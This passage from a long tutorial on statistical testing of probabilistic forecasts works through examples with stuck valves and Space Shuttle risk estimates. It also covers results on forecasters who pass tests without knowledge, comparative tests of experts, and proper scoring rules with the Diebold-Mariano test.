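Suppose valves stick independently of one another, and 14 of 200 stick in the first year. Over a longer period, 140 of 2,000 stick, which is also 7%. The table compares both records with what each engineer expected. A two-sided 5% test of the smaller record rejects a forecast if the chance in the third column is 2.5% or less.

| Forecast | Expected out of 200 | Chance of a count at least as far from expected as 14, in the same direction | Expected out of 2,000 | Distance of 140 from the expected count |
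|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 0.006% | 40 | 16 standard deviations above |
| 5% | 10 | 13% | 100 | 4.1 standard deviations above |
| 10% | 20 | 9% | 200 | 4.5 standard deviations below |

After 200 valves, the test rejects the forecast of 2% but not the other two, so the owner cannot reject the null hypothesis that at least one forecast is exact. After 2,000 valves, the test rejects all three, and the owner can conclude that none is exact.

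The likelihood ratio still favours 5% over 10%, by only about 1.4 to 1 after 14 stuck valves in 200 but by about 34 to 1 after 140 in 2,000. The larger ratio means that 5% fits the record much better than 10% does, although both fit it badly. An owner who took it as proof that the 5% forecast is correct would order spare parts for 100 stuck valves per 2,000 and then need parts for about 140.

A skeptic who bets against the engineers reaches the same conclusions. Suppose he bets on a rival probability of 7%, chosen in advance, and starts with a separate dollar against each engineer. After the first 200 valves he has about $2,400 from betting against 2%, $2.10 against 5% and $3.00 against 10%. The smallest amount, $2.10, is very little evidence against the null hypothesis that at least one engineer is correct. After 2,000 valves the smallest amount is about $1,860, far above the $20 needed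 to reject that hypothesis. Because he bets on the same rival probability against all three, the smallest amount comes from betting against the forecast that best fits the record.

The engineers' forecasts can still be useful even if the test rejects all three, because a combination of them can fit the data well. For example, the average of the two higher forecasts is 7.5%, which implies 150 stuck valves in 2,000. The observed count of 140 is less than one standard deviation below that.

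The engineers could also be right about different valves. Suppose 1,200 of the valves come from one supplier and have a 5% chance of sticking, and the other 800 come from another and have a 10% chance. The expected number that stick is 60 + 80 = 140. For each valve, one of the engineers stated the right probability, but the at-least-one null requires the same engineer to be right about every valve. The test therefore correctly rejects the null if the records identify the supplier. To find out whether the engineers were each right about some valves, the owner would have to test the forecasts separately for each supplier.

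### The surviving set

The tester can learn more from the surviving set, meaning the forecasts that the data have not rejected, than from a single verdict on all the forecasts. For 200 valves, this set depends on the count as follows.

| Stuck valves out of 200 | Surviving forecasts |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1–3 | 2% |
| 4–8 | 2% and 5% |
| 9–11 | 5% |
| 12–16 | 5% and 10% |
| 17–29 | 10% |
| 30 or more | None |

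If one engineer's forecast is exact, it survives the test with a probability of at least 95%. When it does, the highest surviving forecast is at least as high as the true probability. The owner can therefore use the highest surviving forecast as an upper bound without knowing which engineer is right, and the bound is too low in at most 5% of records. With 14 stuck valves, the bound is 10%.

A tester who needs only an upper bound can get a tighter one by testing just whether each forecast is too high, with the full 5% in that direction. If 12 valves stick, the two-sided test keeps the 10% forecast because the chance of 12 or fewer under that forecast is 3.2%. The one-sided test rejects it, so the upper bound falls from 10% to 5%. The tester has to choose which test to use before seeing the count.

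The guarantee holds only if one of the engineers is right. If the true probability is 7%, there is about a 25% chance that at most 11 valves stick. The highest forecast to survive the two-sided test is then 5% or lower, so the supposed upper bound is below the truth five times as often as the guarantee allows. If 9 to 11 valves stick, only one forecast survives. This can be especially misleading, because the data seem to have identified the correct forecast when they have only ruled out the other two.

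After 140 stuck valves in 2,000, no forecast survives, so there is no upper bound and the owner should stop assuming that one of the engineers is right. He can still calculate a confidence interval, which is the set of probabilities that survive when he tests every probability from 0% to 100%. That interval runs from about 5.9% to 8.2%. For the smaller record of 14 in 200, it runs from about 4% to 11%, so assuming that one of the engineers is right lowers the upper bound only from 11% to 10%.

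The surviving set is more useful when the forecasts change from one event to the next, because the interval then has no single probability to cover. The tester can run a Z test or a betting test on each forecaster's record, and use the surviving forecasters' highest forecast for the next event as an upper bound on its probability. With betting tests, he can update this bound as often as he likes, because an exact forecaster has at most a 5% chance of ever being rejected. The bound therefore holds for every event in the sequence with probability at least 95%.

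### What it costs to add forecasts

The combined test controls false alarms for a set of forecasts of any size, but it loses power as the set grows because each added forecast must also be rejected.

In the example, if the true probability is 7%, a test of the 5% forecast alone has about a 24% chance of rejecting it after 200 valves. The chance of rejecting all three forecasts is below one in 10,000, because no count from 1 to 29 leads to rejection of all three. With 2,000 valves, the test rejects all three if the count is between about 120 and 173, which is too high for the 5% forecast and too low for the 10% forecast. Its power is then about 96%. If a fourth engineer forecasts 8%, that range shrinks to between about 120 and 136, and the power drops to about a third. The test would no longer reject the null at the actual count of 140.

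A group of forecasters can therefore protect itself by including many different forecasts. If its members cover every percentage point from 1% to 20%, the survival of one forecast is very weak evidence of their skill. It is even weaker evidence if forecasts can be added after seeing the data, because anyone who knows that 7% of the valves stuck can propose 7%. For the all-exact null, a larger set instead gives the tester more chances to find a wrong forecast, though he needs stronger evidence against each one.

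Saikali and Berger warn that intersection-union tests often have poor power, and construct more powerful tests for pairs of hypotheses with independent data (*More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem*, 1998). One version divides the p-values from 0% to 50% into ten bands of five percentage points, and rejects both hypotheses if both p-values fall in the same band. The false-alarm rate is still at most 5%, because a true hypothesis at the edge of its allowed range has only a 5% chance of getting a p-value in the same band as the other p-value.

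This test can give strange results. It would reject both hypotheses if their p-values were 47% and 48%, when there is hardly any evidence against either, but not if they were 4% and 6%. Berger concedes in his exchange with Senn that similar tests he and Hsu devised for generic drugs are counterintuitive. The band test also requires independent p-values, so it would not work for engineers who forecast the same valves.

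### Wald's test

A tester with only two forecasts may prefer to choose between them. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for this in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. The tester updates the likelihood ratio after every event and stops as soon as it strongly favours one forecast.

To compare forecasts of 5% and 10%, the tester starts with a ratio of 1. Each stuck valve halves it, because sticking is half as probable under 5%. Each working valve multiplies it by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056. The tester chooses 5% if the ratio reaches 20 and 10% if it falls to 1/20. If the first five valves all stick, the tester chooses 10%. Choosing 5% takes at least 56 working valves.

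If the true probability is 10%, the ratio is the wealth of a skeptic who bets on 5% against an exact forecast, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The same argument applies with the forecasts exchanged if the true probability is 5%. Wald's own formula gives slightly less extreme thresholds of 19 and 1/19 for these error rates, because it assumes the ratio stops exactly at a threshold.

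When one of the forecasts is right, the tester needs about 145 to 170 valves on average with this method, compared with about 290 for a test with a fixed number of valves and 5% error rates in both directions.

However, both error guarantees assume that the true probability is one of the two named values. If it is 7%, the test still selects one of them, after about 270 valves on average. It selects 5% about 60% of the time and 10% about 40% of the time, and the result does not show that both are wrong. A skeptic who bets on 7% against both forecasts could detect that they are wrong, but he would need about 800 valves for his average log wealth against the 5% forecast to reach the rejection level.

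*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) describes a method of ranking two forecasters that can favour one even when both are wrong. The first forecaster's score is the probability of the observed outcomes under her forecasts, divided by the sum of their probabilities under each forecaster's forecasts. In the paper's example, the chance of rain each day is 50%, but the first forecaster always says 60% and the second always says 10%. The ranking should still move towards the first forecaster, and on average it would favour her by 20 to 1 after about six days.

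With 140 stuck valves in 2,000, the 5% forecaster would score 97% against the 10% forecaster. This is the probability that someone would give to the 5% forecast if she had assumed the rate was either 5% or 10% and started with even odds. It is not the probability that the forecast is right, since the tests have rejected both forecasts.

### The Space Shuttle estimates

The Space Shuttle Challenger was lost in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the investigating commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one.

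If the probability p is the same for every flight and the flights are independent, the chance of 24 successes followed by a loss is

(1 − p)^24 × p.

The probability of 24 successes followed by a loss is about 0.79% if the chance of loss per flight is 1/100, as the engineers estimated, and 0.001% if it is 1/100,000, as the managers estimated. The record therefore favours the engineers by about 790 to 1. Almost all of this evidence came from the flight that was lost. After the 24 successes, the ratio favoured the managers by about 1.3 to 1, and reaching 20 to 1 would have taken about 300 flights without a loss. Feynman criticised NASA for treating earlier successful flights as evidence of safety, and by this calculation they were very weak evidence.

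Other estimates fit as well as the engineers' or better, so a ratio of 790 to 1 doesn't show that the engineers were right. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) lists two earlier risk analyses of the Shuttle. One put the risk at 1 in 35, and the other put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The table includes 1 in 35, 1 in 1,000 (the most pessimistic end of that range) and an estimate of 1 in 10.

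| Estimated chance of loss per flight | Chance of a loss by flight 25 | Chance of no loss in the first 24 flights | Chance of a first loss on flight 25 exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% | 99.98% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.47% | 97.6% | 0.10% |
| 1 in 100 | 22% | 79% | 0.79% |
| 1 in 35 | 52% | 50% | 1.42% |
| 1 in 10 | 93% | 8% | 0.80% |

A two-sided 5% test rejects an estimate if either of the first two chances is 2.5% or less. It rejects 1 in 100,000 easily and 1 in 1,000 narrowly, but does not reject the other three. It would not reject any estimate between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 7. The record fits 1 in 10 as well as it fits 1 in 100, although the expected number of losses in 100 flights is ten under the first estimate and one under the second.

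People test the Shuttle estimates because a Shuttle was lost, and choosing a test after seeing the outcome would normally make a rejection suspect. But the evidence against 1 in 100,000 is strong enough to reject it even after allowing for this. If a hundred programmes had each made 25 flights with that risk, the chance that any of them lost a vehicle would be only about 2.5%. The managers' number may not have come from a calculation. According to *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, NASA stopped risk analysis during the Apollo programme because the estimates were disturbingly high and might worry the public.

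The flights were even less informative about the Shuttle's main engines. Feynman heard estimates of the chance of engine failure per mission of 1 in 100,000 from NASA management, 1 in 10,000 from the manufacturer's engineers, 1 in 300 from engineers at NASA's Marshall centre, and 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent consultant. If we read these as chances of losing the vehicle, even the highest gives about a 60% chance of no such loss in 25 flights, so the flights would not rule out any of the estimates. Feynman looked at about 250,000 seconds of engine operation, mostly on test stands, with around 16 serious failures. That record contains much more information, but a serious failure on a test stand isn't the same event as a failed mission, and engineers had fixed many of the faults.

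In a later NASA analysis, *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) applied the agency's then-current risk model to the Shuttle as it had been at earlier stages. He found that the risk had barely improved over the first 25 flights, which supports using one probability for all of them. A press report reproduced in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) gives the estimated risk as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. Benjamin and colleagues, drawing on the same line of work, give 1 in 12 for the first flight.

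With the figures in the press report, the chance of getting through the first 24 flights without a loss is about 7%. The test therefore does not reject the retrospective estimate, but the flight record gives no reason to prefer it to the engineers' 1 in 100. That reason has to come from the risk model, whose makers built it after the loss of Challenger and the loss of a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. They knew which parts had failed and how. The first 25 flights aren't an independent test of an estimate that already takes the Challenger accident into account.

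Benjamin and colleagues tried to separate hindsight from what analysts could have known. They lowered the model's probabilities for the two kinds of failure that destroyed Challenger and Columbia, as if neither accident had happened. This reduced the estimated risk just before the 25th flight to roughly 1 in 50, about a fifth of the full retrospective estimate. The result suggests that a detailed analysis at the time would have come much closer to the engineers' figure than to 1 in 10.

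NASA's Shuttle programme manager, John Shannon, told the newspaper that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. That may be true of the exact figure, but there was already evidence that the risk was high. Feynman reports that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, and he considered 1 in 50 a more reasonable failure rate for mature designs. The Shuttle used two solid rockets, so at that rate the risk from them alone was about 1 in 25 per flight. The seals in those rockets had also eroded on previous flights, which the designers had not expected and could not fully explain.

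## Why a lone forecaster can pass without knowledge and a rival changes this

The tests described so far can catch honest mistakes. But a forecaster whose pay or reputation depends on the result may choose forecasts because they will pass, without knowing anything about the events.

A forecaster can pass some tests without knowing anything about the outcomes. One who always says 50% can't fail Spiegelhalter's test. If a skeptic bets every day as if the chance of rain were 15%, a forecaster who knows this can also say 15% every day, and the skeptic's wealth stays at $1.

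A test is manipulable if a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can pass it with high probability, whatever the outcomes. She may choose her forecasts at random. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) defines the probability of passing over her random choices alone, so the definition requires no assumption about how the outcomes are generated.

Whether an ignorant expert can pass a test matters when a tester uses a contract to attract only informed experts. The contract offers an expert a reward for her forecasts but imposes a larger penalty if the test rejects them. Suppose the reward is worth 10 to the expert, the penalty costs her 100, and the test rejects exact forecasts 5% of the time. An informed expert expects to gain 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5, so she accepts. If the test is manipulable, an ignorant expert can also keep her risk of failure down to 5%, so she accepts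 too. A penalty above 200 would deter both experts.

### Calibration without knowledge

In 1998, Foster and Vohra proved that the calibration test is manipulable, meaning that a forecaster can pass it without knowing anything about the weather, but she has to randomise. If her forecasts were predictable, an opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever she said less than 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Each forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 percentage points. If she randomises, the opponent may know her method and all her past forecasts, but he has to choose today's weather without knowing today's forecast.

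In one method, the forecaster uses only multiples of 10%. Each day, if some number has no error so far, she uses it. Otherwise, she looks for two neighbouring numbers where it has rained too often after the lower one and too seldom after the higher one. Such a pair always exists because it can't rain too seldom after forecasts of 0% or too often after forecasts of 100%.

Suppose the days when the forecaster said 40% have included 6 more wet days than that forecast implied, and the days when she said 50% have included 3 fewer. She picks her next forecast at random, saying 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. Rain would make her record worse at 40% and better at 50%, and a dry day would do the opposite. The sum of the two squared errors is 45, and on average it rises by about 0.7 if it rains and 0.6 if it stays dry. If she said 40% for certain, the opponent could raise it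 by 7.6 by making it rain. With more closely spaced forecasts to choose from and a long enough record, she can make her average calibration error as small as she likes.

A forecaster can pass a calibration test without ever looking at the sky, by choosing each number only to improve the calibration of her own record. Someone with real knowledge may do worse on the same test. In an example from Foster and Vohra, it rains every other day, and a forecaster says 90% before each wet day and 10% before each dry one. His forecasts are not calibrated, but they are far more informative than a constant forecast of 50%, which is calibrated.

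A forecaster without knowledge can still pass when the test looks only at selected days, such as those that follow two wet days. Foster and Vohra describe a later theorem showing that a randomising forecaster can become calibrated in the long run on the days picked by each of a whole collection of rules, which can include every rule that a computer program could carry out. Her next forecast may still be far from the true probability, even though her past forecasts match the frequencies.

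### The minimax argument

In 2003, the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved, by treating the test as a game, that the problem isn't specific to calibration. If a test reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days and passes an exact forecaster with a probability of at least 95%, whatever process produces the weather, then an ignorant forecaster can also pass it with a probability of at least 95% on every possible sequence of outcomes.

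1. An opponent chooses the weather and the forecaster chooses the forecasts. She wins if she passes the test.
2. Suppose the opponent has to reveal his method first. He may use dice, but any method he reveals implies a definite probability of rain for each day, given the days before it.
3. The forecaster calculates these probabilities and announces them. Her forecasts are exact, so she passes with a probability of at least 95%.
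4. She therefore has a good reply to every method. According to the minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, she must also have a single randomised strategy that wins at least 95% of the time without knowing the opponent's method.
5. This strategy works even if the opponent simply picks one fixed sequence of wet and dry days. It therefore works on every sequence, and using it requires no knowledge of the weather.

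The argument relies on the guarantee that the test rarely rejects an exact forecaster. Foster and Vohra prove their calibration result the same way, except that the forecaster in step 3 rounds each probability to the nearest number on a fixed list.

Sandroni's theorem assumes that the forecaster knows the test. Keeping the test secret helps less than one might expect, because she can treat it as a random choice among known tests. If each of those tests rarely rejects an exact forecaster, a test chosen at random from them also rarely does, so the theorem applies to the random choice too.

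According to Foster and Vohra, later work extended the theorem to tests with no deadline for a verdict, as long as they use only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, found that an ignorant forecaster can't pass some tests, but that these tests have to use predictions that depend on data not yet observed.

Therefore, if a lone forecaster knows such a test and has a motive to pass it, a pass is little evidence that she knows anything about the events. The tests are still useful for evaluating forecasters who don't tailor their forecasts to pass. For example, the inflation models that Grob and colleagues rejected were built to forecast inflation rather than to pass a betting test.

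### Tests that escape the argument

Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, require the forecaster to give a complete theory before the first outcome: a probability of rain for every day after every possible history. For each theory, the tester chooses a set of infinite outcome sequences on which it passes. The theory gives this set a probability of 1, so a true theory is certain to pass. But the set is topologically small (a countable union of nowhere dense sets), and most other processes, in the same topological sense, give it a probability of zero.

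A set of sequences can be small in this sense without being improbable. For example, the sequences in which it rains on half of all days in the long run form a small set, but if a fair coin toss decided each day's weather, one of them would occur with probability one.

Dekel and Feinberg proved that some tests of this kind are not manipulable, but their proof relies on the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni give a nonmanipulable test that doesn't require this assumption, with explicit formulas for the sequences on which each theory passes.

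In a simplified version of their test, the tester lists some sequences in advance, such as "always dry" and "one wet day, then always dry". He rejects a theory if the outcomes follow a listed sequence for long enough and then depart from it. Suppose the theory treats rain each day as the toss of a fair coin. Six dry days in a row then have a probability of 1/64, so he rejects the theory if the first six days are dry and it rains later. He requires seven matching days for the second sequence on the list, eight for the third, and so on. If the theory is true, his chance of rejecting it is at most 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 1/32.

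An ignorant forecaster who draws a theory at random can't protect herself against every sequence. Under any theory, the chance that the record starts with at least t dry days and later has rain shrinks towards zero as t grows. For some t, perhaps a million days, this chance is below 1/64 for 99% of the theories she might draw. If the first t days are dry and it later rains, she fails with a probability of at least 99%. The tester needs her complete theory because the rule depends on the probability of an endless dry spell under that theory.

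The example also shows that this protection is weak, since a million dry days may be extremely improbable. Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge that, for any finite list of processes and any test that rarely rejects a true theory, an ignorant forecaster can make her rejection unlikely under every process on the list. Dekel and Feinberg concede that their own test has a similar limit. If the true process gives each infinite sequence a probability of zero, as coin tossing does, the sequences on which an ignorant forecaster is certain to fail have a total probability of zero. Their test also excludes people who forecast well from day to day but have no complete theory.

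Another way to stop an ignorant forecaster from passing is to restrict which theories the forecaster may use. Suppose everyone accepts that the chance of rain is the same every day and that days are independent. The forecaster must name one number in advance, and a long record will refute any number that is clearly wrong. Step 3 of the minimax argument then fails. If the opponent secretly draws a daily chance of either 10% or 90%, the truthful forecast starts at 50% and moves towards one of these values as the days pass. The rules forbid a forecast that changes, and any constant number will fail in at least half of the draws.

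*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) applies this idea to a much wider class of theories, which includes the standard processes used in statistics. The expert can start without knowing everything, but must name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. An informed expert passes the test, and an uninformed one can't manipulate it. However, the tester has to know in advance that the true process belongs to the class. If it doesn't, the test may reject an expert who is right.

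A tester can also use his own beliefs about the possible processes in the test. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) shows that a likelihood test can then separate informed from uninformed experts, with high probability according to the tester's beliefs. The test rejects informed experts who forecast processes that the tester would quickly learn to predict himself. *Mostly Calibrated* (Feinberg and Lambert, 2011) presents a test based on calibration that also rejects informed experts on a topologically small set of processes.

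The minimax argument shows that a strategy for passing exists, but not that anyone can compute it. Foster and Vohra describe a test that treats the outcomes as a large number followed by its factors. The test is quick to run, but an ignorant forecaster can pass it only if she can factor large numbers, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. She can still pass the usual calibration tests, because the method of choosing between neighbouring numbers needs hardly any computation.

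### Adding an informed rival

The situation changes if a second expert knows the true process. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) use the likelihood ratio to select the expert whose forecasts gave the whole record of outcomes the higher probability.

An example shows why the minimax argument no longer works. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each day in advance to set its chance of rain at either 90% or 10%, and keeps the list secret. For anyone who hasn't seen the list, the chance of rain is 50% every day, and the outcomes look just like fair coin tosses. A test of a lone forecaster therefore has to pass someone who says 50% every day.

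Now a rival who has seen the list joins, and she forecasts 90% or 10% to match it. On average, the record favours her by 20 to 1 after about eight days. The 50% forecast, which was a winning reply in step 3, now loses. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's terms, a random choice among processes normally reduces to a single process, but it doesn't when an expert knows which one was chosen.

The uninformed expert may still avoid losing if his forecasts are close to the informed expert's. Al-Najjar and Weinstein prove that, within a fixed, finite time, either the test very probably selects the informed expert or the two experts' forecasts have been close on all but a limited number of days.

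A short calculation gives an idea of the time needed. Let L be the probability of the record under the uninformed expert's forecasts, divided by its probability under the informed expert's. If the true chance of rain is p and the uninformed expert says q, that day multiplies √L on average by

√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)).

This equals 1 if q = p, and is at most 0.995 if the forecasts differ by 10 percentage points or more. After 600 days with a difference that large, the expected value of √L is below 0.05, so the chance that the uninformed expert is level or ahead is below 5%. If the forecasts differ by 20 points or more, about 150 days are enough for the same bound. These bounds hold for every process and every strategy, and the days don't have to be consecutive.

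An uninformed expert might copy his rival's forecast from the day before. This is useless with the secret list, because each day's chance is drawn separately. If probabilities change slowly, copying could keep his forecasts close to the truth, but then the tester usually loses little by following him.

### Cross-calibration

*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) extends the calibration test to several experts. Its cross-calibration test divides the range of probabilities into equal intervals, and each expert names one interval every day. The tester groups the days by the combination of intervals named. An expert passes if, in every combination that keeps recurring, the frequency of events settles inside the interval that expert named. Suppose one expert repeatedly gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise while another gives 30%. If the intervals are narrow enough,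 the frequency on those occasions can't fall inside both experts' intervals, so at least one of them must fail.

In the invented town, the man in the windowless room, who always says 30%, is calibrated when a tester judges him alone. Cross-calibration groups his days by what the forecaster at the window said. It rains on half of the days when she says 50% and on a tenth of the days when she says 10%, so he fails and she passes. A forecaster can therefore fail this test because he lacks a rival's information, even if he used his own perfectly.

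Feinberg and Stewart prove that an expert who knows the true process passes their test with probability 1, whatever the other experts do. An ignorant expert can pass alongside that expert only if the two name the same or neighbouring intervals on all but finitely many days. Any strategy the ignorant expert uses therefore fails with probability 1, except on a topologically small set of true processes. Unlike Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test, this test has no fixed limit on how long the ignorant expert can go before failing.

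The guarantees weaken when no expert is informed. An ignorant expert who knows the others' strategies can pass, because the others' forecasts and the tester's rule together amount to a known test of a lone forecaster. Foster and Vohra also report a result by Olszewski and Sandroni on tests that compare experts in order to select one who knows the truth. If none of the experts knows it, they can all pass with false forecasts, whatever the data and without coordinating.

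A stricter version of cross-calibration makes the intervals non-overlapping, so that a frequency on a boundary counts for only one of them. If two ignorant experts can't coordinate their random choices, they can't both pass this version, except on a topologically small set of outcome sequences. However, it also fails some informed experts. If the true chance of rain rises towards 20% without reaching it, an informed expert keeps naming the interval below 20%, but the frequency converges to exactly 20%, which belongs to the next interval.

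These results apply to infinite records, and the basic test performs badly on finite ones. In *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Strähl and Ziegel simulated a forecaster who knew the true probabilities and a rival who knew only one of the two quantities that determined them. With five intervals for each forecaster, there are 25 combinations, some so rare that chance alone can push the event's frequency in those periods outside the right interval. The informed forecaster passed in only 11% of simulations with 10,000 periods, 33% with 100,000 and 85% with a million.

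Strähl and Ziegel therefore developed statistical tests, which allow for chance, and extended the idea to forecasts of quantities. Their null hypothesis is that a forecaster's PITs are uniform whatever the other forecasters predict. In one of their examples, the outcome follows a bell curve whose width varies. One forecaster knows the width each time, and the other knows only how widths are distributed. Both have uniform PITs when tested alone. But in the cases where the informed forecaster predicts an unusually wide curve, too many outcomes fall in the tails of the other's distribution, and a test that uses both forecasts can detect this. For yes-or-no events, a tester can do something similar with the weighted Z described earlier by letting the weights depend on the rival's forecast.

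### When neither expert is right

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's guarantee depends on one of the experts being informed, which a tester often can't know. In Kavaler and Smorodinsky's example, where the forecasters say 60% and 10% and the true chance is 50%, the likelihood ratio clearly favours the first forecaster within about a week on average. A two-sided binomial test would need about 190 days to have an 80% chance of rejecting her forecast. For most of that time, the tester would clearly favour her forecast over her rival's and have little evidence that it was wrong.

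A longer record would be enough to reject both forecasts. Both forecasters would also eventually fail cross-calibration, provided the intervals are narrow enough to separate 50% from 60%.

Even if one of two experts is right, the record may never show which. Suppose they forecast 50% and 60% on the first day and agree every day after that. The likelihood ratio then stays at 1.2 or 0.8, depending on the first outcome, and further data cannot separate them. *On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) therefore allows a test to return no verdict, but requires that it never name the wrong expert when the other is correct.

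Cross-calibration can fail to distinguish between two experts even when the record rules one of them out. Suppose one of two experts gives rain a 0% chance on the first day, it rains, and the experts agree from then on. Cross-calibration ignores the first day because that combination of forecasts never recurs, so it may pass both experts. The likelihood ratio rules out the expert who said 0%, but it doesn't show that the other expert's forecasts were right.

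## Testing which of two forecasts is better

Someone choosing between two forecasters may care only about which one to follow, not whether either is exact. Testers usually give each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known, then compare the two forecasters' average penalties.

### Proper scores

The two most common penalties are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score is (y − p)², where p is the forecast probability of an event and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. If the forecast chance of rain is 10%, the penalty on a wet day is 0.81 under the Brier score and 2.30 under the logarithmic score. On a dry day, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.11.

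Both scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster minimises her expected penalty by stating the true probability. The absolute error, |y − p|, is a natural penalty that lacks this property (Choe and Ramdas, 2021, *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*). If the chance of rain is 30%, a forecaster expects an absolute error of 0.42 if she says 30%, but only 0.30 if she says 0%.

If an event has true probability π, the expected Brier score of a forecast p is

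π(1 − p)² + (1 − π)p² = (p − π)² + π(1 − π).

The last term is the same for every forecaster, so it disappears when we compare two of them. The expected difference between the scores of forecasts q and p is therefore

(q − π)² − (p − π)².

The forecast closer to the true probability, π, has the better expected score, and the tester can estimate the difference without knowing π. For the pump with a 4% chance of failure, the expected penalty is 0.0032 lower for the engineer who says 2% than for the one who says 10% (0.0036 − 0.0004).

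The difference between two forecasters' total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the whole record, so the logarithmic score and the likelihood ratio always rank the forecasters in the same order.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

One forecaster can get a better average score than another by luck. The usual way to check for this is a test that the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. Its null hypothesis is that the two forecasters' expected scores are equal on average. To show that forecaster A is better than forecaster B, the tester uses a one-sided version, in which the null hypothesis is that A is no better than B.

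For each event, let d be B's penalty minus A's. The test statistic is

T = √n × (average of d) / s,

where s measures how much d varies. If A is no better than B, T exceeds 1.645 in at most about 5% of long records.

If the differences on separate days are unrelated, s is their ordinary standard deviation. If they are related, the tester also has to include the covariances between nearby days when calculating s. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 between differences one day apart, 0.25 between those two days apart, and keeps halving with each further day, s² triples and the test needs three times as many days. The test also assumes that the pattern of differences is reasonably stable over time, which is hard to check.

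The Diebold-Mariano test can fail to show that one forecast is better even when the likelihood ratio clearly favours it. When 140 of 2,000 valves stuck, the likelihood ratio favoured a forecast of 5% over one of 10% by about 34 to 1. The total difference in logarithmic score is ln(34), or about 3.5, but its standard deviation is about 8.5. T is therefore only about 0.4, far too low to reject the hypothesis that the 5% forecast is no better.

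The two results differ because 34 to 1 is strong evidence only if one of the forecasts is exact. If the true probability is 7%, neither forecast is exact, and the 10% forecast would have the better logarithmic score in about a third of records of this length.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose each event has a true probability of 50%. One forecaster always says 50% and another always says 60%. The first has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. The second scores 0.16 when the event happens, which is better by 0.09, and 0.36 when it doesn't, which is worse by 0.11. The first forecaster's average advantage is therefore 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

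For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, the number of independent questions needed is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.1/0.01)² ≈ 620.

With 100 questions, the test has a power of only about 26%. The forecaster who says 60% would even have the better score in 14% of such records.

Rejecting the 60% forecast as inexact takes only about 150 questions at the same significance level and power. Comparing the two forecasts is harder because 60% has a better expected Brier score than 50% whenever the true probability is above 55%. The tester therefore has to distinguish 50% from 55% instead of from 60%, and halving the gap requires four times as much data. Using the logarithmic score hardly helps, since the test would still require about 610 questions.

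More generally, if one forecaster is exact and the other is always off by the same amount g, the Brier comparison needs about 24.7 × π(1 − π)/g² questions. For forecasts of 50% and 55%, it needs about 2,500 questions.

A simulation published by Metaculus suggests that these numbers are typical of forecasting tournaments. It drew true probabilities evenly between 0% and 100% and compared a perfect forecaster with others whose forecasts contained random errors. The simulation applied these errors to the logarithm of the odds, so the same error moved a 50% forecast by more percentage points than a 95% forecast. It then compared the forecasters' logarithmic scores using a paired t-test, which is nearly the same as the Diebold-Mariano test when questions are independent.

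Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the result was significant less than half the time. One of the noisy forecasters was off by 6.5 percentage points on average and still beat the perfect forecaster in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. The forecaster in the example above who always says 60% would beat the perfect forecaster equally often. By a rough calculation, a one-sided test would need about 600 questions to distinguish the noisy forecaster from the perfect one with 80% power, although the simulation used a different score and a wide range of probabilities.

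If 100 questions can't reveal a difference between two forecasts, that difference doesn't matter for many decisions. But an error of ten percentage points matters to someone whose decision changes at 55%, and a tournament of ordinary length would probably not detect it.

### Better every time or better on average

The claim that one forecaster is no better than another can mean that she is no better on any occasion, given what was known at the time, or that she is no better on average. A test can reject the first claim even when the second is true.

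In an example from Choe and Ramdas, one forecaster's expected score is better than her rival's by 0.1 every Sunday and worse by 1 on every other day. A powerful test will reject the claim that she is never better, but relying on her forecasts all week would be a mistake because she is worse on average.

Henzi and Ziegel test the every-step null, that one forecast is at least as good as the other every time. With the Brier score, 60% is at least as good as 50% on every question only if each true probability is at least 55%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. A skeptic can therefore bet against this null as he would bet against a forecast of 55%. If he correctly believes that the true probability is 50%, his average log wealth reaches the log of $20 after about 600 questions. As in the earlier betting tests, he can stop at any time, but the test usually has less power than a t-test with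 a fixed sample size.

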